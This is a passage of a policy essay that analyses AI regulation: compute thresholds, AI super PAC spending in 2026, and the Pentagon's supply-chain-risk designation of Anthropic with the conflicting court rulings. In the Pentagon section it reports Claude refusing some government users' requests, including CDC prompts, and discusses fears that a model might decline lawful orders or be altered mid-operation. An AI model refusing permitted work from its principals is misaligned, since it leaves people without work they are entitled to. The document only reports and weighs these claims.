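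A computing threshold can also miss dangerous models. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at mathematics and coding than many much larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, say it almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's threshold. They also ask what should count as training, for example whether to include the computing power used in failed runs or to generate artificial training data. States could answer differently and so regulate different models. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore prefer a threshold based on a company's spending.

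Anthropic's $1 billion research test bears on whether the capture charge is fair. It would cover a lab that has plenty of investors but no revenue, while SB 53 would spare that lab its full duties. Provos sees the test as a trap for challengers, which fits the bidding model. But two people outside Anthropic had recommended a similar test a year earlier, for reasons unrelated to protecting the company. A lab can also build a dangerous model before it earns any revenue.

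Anthropic suggests that it may eventually make sense to base the threshold on what models can do, not only on training costs. The proposal leaves open whether a capability test would replace only the threshold of 10^25 operations or the financial test as well. If the financial test stayed, a small lab with a powerful model would remain exempt. Without it, the law would apply to small companies fairly quickly. Ball expects any given capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. If that holds for training, a dangerous model that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $10 million in two years, and a company with a few dozen employees might need an outside evaluator and a security program designed to stop foreign spies.

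That would be a serious barrier to entry, and possibly a justified one. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company develops it, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A legislature could reduce the conflict between safety and competition by exempting small companies from most duties but not from safety tests, and by paying for the tests itself. Anthropic proposes public or pooled funding for evaluators, though mainly to keep them independent of the companies they judge.

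In California, the Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature has to adopt any change. Those amendments deserve at least as much scrutiny for capture as the original law.

### Effects and motives

There is no good evidence so far that a frontier safety law has raised prices or driven a developer out of the American market, but SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and the RAISE Act doesn't take effect until 2027. Nobody has published a study of market entry before and after the laws, and one would be hard to do with only a handful of companies near the thresholds. Complying with SB 53 costs little, so the law is unlikely to have a large effect. SB 1047 might have had one, through liability and the threat of a shutdown order, but it never became law. Anthropic's federal proposal could have one if Congress adopted both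 the power to block models and a capability threshold that reached small firms.

Anthropic's motives are harder to judge. In 2024 it asked for weaker enforcement and withheld its support until it got some of the changes it wanted. If it had mainly wanted to burden its rivals, it would have had good reason to accept the harsher bill. But that bill would also have been expensive for Anthropic, and some of its requests, such as dropping the pricing rule, served its ordinary business interests.

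By 2026 Anthropic was asking for stricter rules than most of its competitors wanted. Fernandez told WIRED that AI systems had become more capable and that self-reporting was no longer enough. A critic could answer that Anthropic had also become much larger, and so could better afford to comply with strict rules. Both changes happened over the same two years, so we can't tell from the timing which one explains Anthropic's position.

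Anthropic's lobbying could also be defensive, like that of the developer with the power-grid promise. Provos notes that in February 2026 Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from stronger ones that it thought required action by the whole industry or the government. Lobbying for a law that binds everyone would then serve Anthropic's interests without being an attempt to push competitors out, and it would be consistent with everything Anthropic says about the danger.

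Congress could learn more about Anthropic's motives from drafting the bill than from the company's speeches. It could offer a version that kept the tests and the blocking power for the largest developers but dropped the $1 billion research threshold, so that challengers were exempt until they had substantial revenue. If Anthropic fought hard to restore the threshold, it would have to explain which dangers from unprofitable labs justified it, and critics could check whether the explanation was sound.

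## Election spending and the fight over state laws

Congress could override the California and New York laws by passing its own, which is called preemption. Preemption matters more to a large developer than a change to any single state law, because it also settles what the other 48 states may do later. In 2026, AI investors, executives and employees spent tens of millions of dollars on elections for the Congress that will probably decide whether to preempt state laws.

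### Attempts to override the states

Two attempts to preempt state AI laws failed in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July against pausing the laws, and supporters tried again in December through a must-pass defense bill and failed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Later that month, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he argued that differing state rules make compliance harder, particularly for startups.

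An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also told another adviser and Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture two months earlier, to draft a bill that would replace conflicting state laws with one national standard. Trump wanted more than simple repeal. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) reported that he also wanted the standard to protect children and respect copyright.

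In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the bill would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer advocates opposed it and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

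The two sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would override less state law than the draft. The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, accept outside audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte stresses that these duties would apply only to developers that spend substantially on AI research. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version.

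Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The change of party may make little difference to the bill because a Democrat helped write it, though Democrats could well ask for narrower preemption.

### Whose costs preemption would lower

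Most startups would save nothing if Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because both laws already exempt them. They might save money if Congress also overrode broader state AI laws, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. Trump's argument about startups is therefore much stronger for the broader laws than for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Developers that the safety laws do cover would save mainly by no longer having to satisfy several states at once. Suppose the first state's law costs a developer $10 million a year and each further state adds $2 million, because most of the paperwork is the same. If ten states had such laws, the developer would pay $28 million. A single federal standard that cost $15 million would save it $13 million a year. That is 2.6 percent of revenue for a challenger earning $500 million, and less than 0.1 percent for a company earning $20 billion.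 (These figures are guesses, and strict federal audits could easily cost more than the state paperwork they replaced.)

Preemption might also remove an advantage Anthropic has from already meeting the state rules. Anthropic can't recover the money it has spent on its safety teams, while a rival with a less extensive safety program would no longer have to catch up. But the advantage is small, since the state laws impose mostly fixed costs of a few million dollars a year.

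The larger effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. If Congress passed no replacement, Anthropic would again bear the cost of its safety measures alone, like the developer with the power-grid promise. If Congress adopted comparable federal duties, Anthropic would keep whatever advantage it has and deal with one regulator instead of many.

When Anthropic first gave money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, it described the group as opposing preemption only "without adequate federal safeguards", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A company would take this position if it believed its own warnings about AI, but also if it wanted to keep its rivals' costs up.

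### Two networks of donors

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of the candidates. Two networks of super PACs did most of the campaigning over AI in 2026.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so the network's main backers have a stake in Anthropic's best-known competitor.

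Public First Action is a nonprofit that two former members of Congress set up in late 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and works with three super PACs. Anthropic is its largest known donor. The two camps differ less than their advertising suggests. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both accept some safeguards and agree on parts of child safety, but they disagree mainly about preemption of state laws.

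It is hard to find out how much either network raised. Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Michigan Public, using OpenSecrets' tally of federal filings, put the total in June at more than $75 million. Pledges, or money in affiliates that file different reports, may explain part of the gap. Matt Sledge of The Intercept found that the network had moved over $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

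Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but it told Axios at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organizers credited the June surge to anger at Leading the Future's attacks on candidates. The contest model leaves out this effect because it assumes that an attack doesn't bring its target new supporters.

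### Company money and personal money

Much of the money was personal, including the gifts from OpenAI's Brockman and Anthropic's Amodei, though newspapers often described the contest as Anthropic against OpenAI. Anthropic's own $40 million came with the condition that nobody could use it to influence an election, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July.

| Donor | Amount | Recipient | Available for election ads? |
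|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $25 million each | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Among the largest gifts | Leading the Future | Yes |
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | No |
| Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees | Over $2.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei | Public First's super PAC | Yes |
| Anthropic employees | Up to $5,000 each per year | AnthroPAC | No, it gives to candidates directly |

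The employee figure comes from a Bloomberg story summarized by InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes AnthroPAC as the kind of corporate committee many large companies have.

For months reporters assumed that Anthropic's first $20 million was paying for campaign ads. Anthropic did not disclose that the money couldn't be used to influence elections until a news site asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First, since politicians and other donors thought it was a match for Leading the Future.

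The restriction also doesn't fully separate Anthropic from the campaign. Tax rules generally require a nonprofit like Public First Action to keep political activity below half its spending. If it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million of other people's money on elections and stay within the limit. Public education can also resemble campaigning. One of the group's ads told voters that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urged them to call him about AI safeguards. Still, Anthropic's company money did not pay for the ads in the most expensive race of the year.

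### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against him. Estimates of the spending in support of him depend on which groups are counted. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the total for all groups that favor AI safety rules at $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

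Some of Leading the Future's ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts at the immigration agency ICE. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's backers. In Texas, the network also ran an ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Lobbying can give officials useful information, as in Lagerlöf's model, but ads like these give voters almost none about the policy at stake.

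Bores lost even though his side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, but one race can't show that money didn't matter or that attack ads work better than supportive ones. Lasher was the favorite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put $10 million behind him. Bores's defeat is also unsurprising under the contest model, where each side's chance equals its share of spending. Counting only AI money, the attack on Bores would have a 30 percent chance of success. Including Bloomberg's $10 million in the attack, since it went to Bores's opponent, raises that to 49 percent.

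The attack may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is not a neutral source, and candidates often rise in the polls once a campaign begins. To know whether the ads helped Bores, we would need polls that tracked voters before and after they saw them.

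Leading the Future also did not gain an ally by defeating Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI policy as Bores.

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PACs partly aim to send them a signal. A legislator who saw $8 million go into attacking Bores might decide to work on something else, but would also have seen $19 million go into defending him. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won a state Senate primary after campaigning openly against AI super PACs.

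### The November results

By election day, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that only 5 percent of the two main networks' money had gone to close general-election races, after $50.7 million of spending in the primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

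Its largest spending in a close race was on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Affiliated super PACs spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million on her, depending on the estimate, and she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First had mixed results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican who lost his seat, and $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who won the nomination and then lost in November.

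Overall win rates would be a misleading measure of how much this spending changes election results. The cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake, on which the AI networks modeled themselves, told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. But White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing safe incumbents may earn a donor some goodwill, but it doesn't change who sits in Congress.

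The losses are also weak evidence that election spending can't work. Democrats did well across the country, and groups that favor light regulation had given more to Republicans than to Democrats, $18.5 million against $11 million by late October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Voters were also angry about data centers and rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Altman had concluded by October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but it may have helped slightly without changing the results.

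Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that such sums drown out ordinary citizens. That claim is hard to reconcile with the November results. The group's concern about access seems better founded, since a member of Congress in a safe seat may still take a donor's call about preemption.

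### How much cancels out, and what would justify it

By late June, according to Rogelberg, groups that wanted lighter rules had spent about $22 million on elections, and groups that wanted stronger rules had spent about $28 million. If we treat this as one contest over federal policy, the side that wanted lighter rules had a 44 percent chance of winning. If both sides had spent a tenth as much, the odds would have been the same and donors would have kept $45 million. But neither side could safely cut back alone. If only the side that wanted lighter rules had cut its spending to $2.2 million, its chance would have fallen to about 7 percent.

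The two sides rarely spent against each other in the same race, with the Bores primary the main exception. Elsewhere they mostly supported candidates in different races, many of whom would have won anyway. In those cases, their spending could cancel out only later, when the lawmakers they supported vote on a bill.

We can use the same model to estimate the stakes implied by the spending. If both sides spent the amounts that served them best, spending $22 million implies a stake of about $89 million, and spending $28 million implies a stake of about $114 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so either stake is around 0.01% of one company's value, and almost any belief that policy affects profits would justify the spending.

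The prospect of stricter future laws explains the spending better than the laws now in force. By the high estimate, SB 53 costs a developer $10 million a year, so the developer would need almost nine years without the law to save $89 million. A 30-day delay to a new model could cost a company with $20 billion in revenue about $1.6 billion, so cutting the chance of one such delay by 6 percentage points would be worth more than $89 million. But donors who feared dangerous AI or the ruin of the American industry might spend as much without expecting any profit.

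Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic had not campaigned for state laws. If so, the network responds more to Anthropic's lobbying than to its safety commitments. It resembles the counterbidding Boudreaux expected whenever a company tries to raise costs for rivals rich enough to fight back. Those rivals have gained nothing from it so far, because Congress has not overridden any state AI law.

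Federal lobbying cost far less than the elections. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, a record for each. The growth rates it gives imply totals of about $3.5 million and $2.2 million for the first half of the year. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter alone. Anthropic and OpenAI reported lobbying on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defense procurement, so only part of their spending can have gone toward the fight over safety laws.

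## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an Anthropic customer and wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. In late February 2026, the government tried to exclude Anthropic from all federal work and from the defense industry. Two federal courts have since disagreed about how much of this was lawful.

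### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

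Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. The terms allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

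In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Over the winter, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

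Both sides were soon arguing in public as well. Amodei published a long essay warning about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them.

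He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies and designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from specified government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

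The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon.

In a March ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026), Lin gave two examples of how far these orders reached. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website. A company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have been a defense contractor.

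### Two laws, two designations

Hegseth signed the formal paperwork on March 3. He relied on two statutes, which define a supply chain risk differently and send legal challenges to different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously alter or otherwise manipulate a product |
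| What the government can do | Keep the supplier out of sensitive military systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it |
| Notice to the supplier | None under the statute | Before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
| Court that heard the case | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Outcome | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

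Both laws require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Why a military buyer might refuse

The government argues that a military has to know its tools will work when it needs them. A model that refuses a lawful order during an operation could get people killed, even if its supplier meant well. In a statement quoted by WFMD, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche argued that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model it builds into sensitive systems.

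The government's only outside support in the D.C. Circuit was a brief from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarizes the brief as arguing that a vendor that can withhold critical technology, alter it, or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The brief also argued that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

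The Pentagon had some evidence for its worry. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles that the company calls a constitution, so Claude might decline a task even if the contract allowed it. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked on more than one occasion. In 2025, for example, it refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. (The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix.)

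Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander could easily hear it as having to ask a company in San Francisco for permission.

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court. According to these reports, the company had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the raid. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon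 before the designation that the company did not object to the use.

Replacing Anthropic as a direct supplier wouldn't have removed all of the risk, because contractors had built Claude into their own products. That is a reasonable argument for a rule that also covers subcontractors.

I think all this is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Either the same worry applies to whichever model replaces Claude, or the Pentagon had another reason to distrust Anthropic in particular.

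### The ruling in California

Judge Lin concluded that the further reason was Anthropic's public criticism. On March 26 she blocked the government's measures, except for the Section 4713 designation, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier, but found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misused Section 3252.

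Her reasoning began with a four-page memo by Michael, which was the government's whole justification. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic answered with evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, but they had no evidence that it had tried or planned to.

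That left trust. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as direct evidence that its speech was a reason for the penalty. The timing also looked bad for the government:

- The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under the same two limits without recording any supply chain concern before March 2.
- Michael dated his memo one business day after Hegseth announced its conclusion. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself.
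- On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and to later talks between the White House and Anthropic about its new Mythos model. She thought neither made sense if officials really feared sabotage.

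I find the memo's date and the email more persuasive than these last two points. The government could trust Mythos to find flaws in software without wanting to depend on Claude in combat. And a supplier's conditions are most dangerous when its product is essential, so the two threats on February 24 were less contradictory than they look. (Forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying you would still be odd.)

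Anthropic's public statements are also hard to separate from its refusal to sign. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) raised doubts about the retaliation claim soon after the company sued. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin required it to prove that, and it offered little beyond the assertion. A cleaner test would be how the government treated a second supplier that refused the same term without publishing essays or giving interviews.

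### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the designation under Section 4713 and declined in April to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing during an active conflict.

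Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion upholding the designation, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Katsas read the statute to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny reports that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no kill switch, but this didn't help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would decide how to train them.

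Katsas also rejected Anthropic's complaint about notice. Anthropic received the government's reasons on March 19 and answered them, and Hegseth rejected its objections on June 3. Katsas therefore thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference. He agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

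Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate", which the statute lists alongside words like "sabotage", to mean deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had been open about its limits. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her worry about the statute's reach seems justified. If training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulation, every frontier developer does it, and the secretary has legal grounds to exclude any of them. The trade association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of greater uncertainty for contractors. The majority might reply that the secretary must still find the exclusion necessary for national security, but it accepted a fairly brief explanation of why no milder measure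 would be enough.

The two courts may both be right about their own statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. The courts are much harder to reconcile on motive, because Hegseth made both designations on the same day and relied heavily on Michael's reasoning for each.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had justified skipping advance notice in a single sentence. It also argued that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups get, and that the majority had ignored Hegseth's words about "defective altruism". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels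 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, and the exclusion remains in force.

### What Anthropic lost

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic expected that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the measures threatened at least 20 times as much revenue as Anthropic would have lost if the government had let the agreement lapse.

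The losses on record are much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched from Claude to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Accounts differ on whether Anthropic lost its government contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon canceled its own, while government lawyers argued in California that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The D.C. Circuit had found in April that the extent of the financial harm was "not fully clear", according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

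The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had by then blocked the measures challenged in her court. But the injunction never covered the Section 4713 designation, which has been in force since March, so Anthropic's growth is some evidence that it could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. The billions it feared losing depended mostly on what the government told everyone else to do.

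Lin's injunction also came quickly, 27 days after the orders, and stopped the broadest measures. The D.C. case has already taken nine months but concerns a smaller part of Anthropic's business.

We can't tell from Anthropic's growth whether the refusal attracted customers, since some may have admired it and others may just have wanted a better model. The evidence that it attracted staff is equally weak. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the refusal was evidently popular with some of the people the company might hope to recruit, but signing a brief is much easier than changing jobs.

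### Did a competitor seek the exclusion?

OpenAI is the clearest winner, since it announced its Pentagon deal the same day. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In a staff memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and said much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were telling the public was lies. He was angry and had just lost the customer, so his account deserves some skepticism. But Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, and OpenAI presumably accepted it.

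If the safety layer can block a request from a military user, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI a version of the risk it excluded Anthropic for. Otherwise, OpenAI probably gave up more than Anthropic was willing to.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI or any other competitor asked for the exclusion. In Lin's account, the demand and the threats came from Pentagon officials, and the memo justifying the designation rested on the Pentagon's own dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI had probably been negotiating before the deadline, but a company that prepares to replace a rival whose customer is unhappy is simply competing. OpenAI did report lobbying on defense procurement in 2026, as did Anthropic. A private request to an official might well leave no trace in court files, so we can't rule one out. (Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, it would most likely have been legal.)

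Anthropic's support from within the industry is some evidence that the exclusion was not an attack by its rivals. The employees of OpenAI and Google signed in their personal capacities, so their support is weak evidence of what their executives wanted. The trade associations' support is better evidence, because companies fund them. TechNet (2026) and three other technology groups backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Several associations told Lin that contractors already had to rework products they sold to the government, and that their members feared similar treatment.

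Both reactions make economic sense. A competitor might gain one contract from Anthropic's exclusion, but it would also be selling to a customer that had just shown it would exclude suppliers who refuse its terms. For a company with a large government business, that risk could easily outweigh the gain.

### Which explanation fits best

The evidence fits rent extraction better than an attack by a rival, though the dispute began as ordinary procurement.

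| What to check | What happened | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Who moved first | The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop limits it had previously accepted | Procurement dispute or extraction |
| What would have ended the pressure | Accepting "all lawful uses" by February 27 | Extraction |
| How similar companies fared | OpenAI got a deal, and Hegseth said other vendors had not objected | Procurement dispute or extraction |
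| How far the penalty reached | At first, every federal agency and every military contractor | Extraction |

Until February 24, the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted different contract terms, and either could walk away. Hegseth then threatened Anthropic with penalties far beyond the contract to get the term he wanted. That is rent extraction in the sense used here, even if he sincerely believed the military needed the term. It differs from McChesney's beer tax example, in which legislators wanted money for themselves. The exclusion that remains in force is closer to ordinary procurement, because it applies only to what the Pentagon and its contractors use for Pentagon work.

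However, government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might have tampered with Claude regardless of what its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. I doubt officials saw it that way in February, since Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation.

The threat also failed to get the Pentagon what it wanted. Anthropic may have valued the two limits, and its reputation for keeping them, at more than the billions at risk. Or it may have thought the courts would block the broadest measures, making its expected loss much smaller.

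Carrying out the failed threat also hurt the Pentagon, which had to replace a product that Hegseth had just praised. The move makes more sense as a warning to others. Lin thought it was presumably aimed at other AI companies and defense contractors, and Henderson expected Anthropic's replacement to draw the same lesson. If so, the exclusion may affect safety mostly by discouraging other developers from asking for limits.

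By both courts' accounts, the dispute began with Anthropic's safety commitment. Lin attributed the penalty to what Anthropic said in defense of its two limits, while Katsas attributed it to the company's refusal to give them up. If Lin is right, the First Amendment gives the next developer that wants such limits some protection when it defends them in public, but if Katsas is right, an official can exclude that developer for refusing to drop them, even if it says nothing publicly.

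## Export controls on Chinese developers and on Anthropic's own models

An export control requires a company to get a government license before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners. The U.S. Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by private letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Anthropic has campaigned for tighter chip export limits, which raise costs for its Chinese competitors. In June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic the same kind of letter.

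### How chip controls raise a competitor's costs

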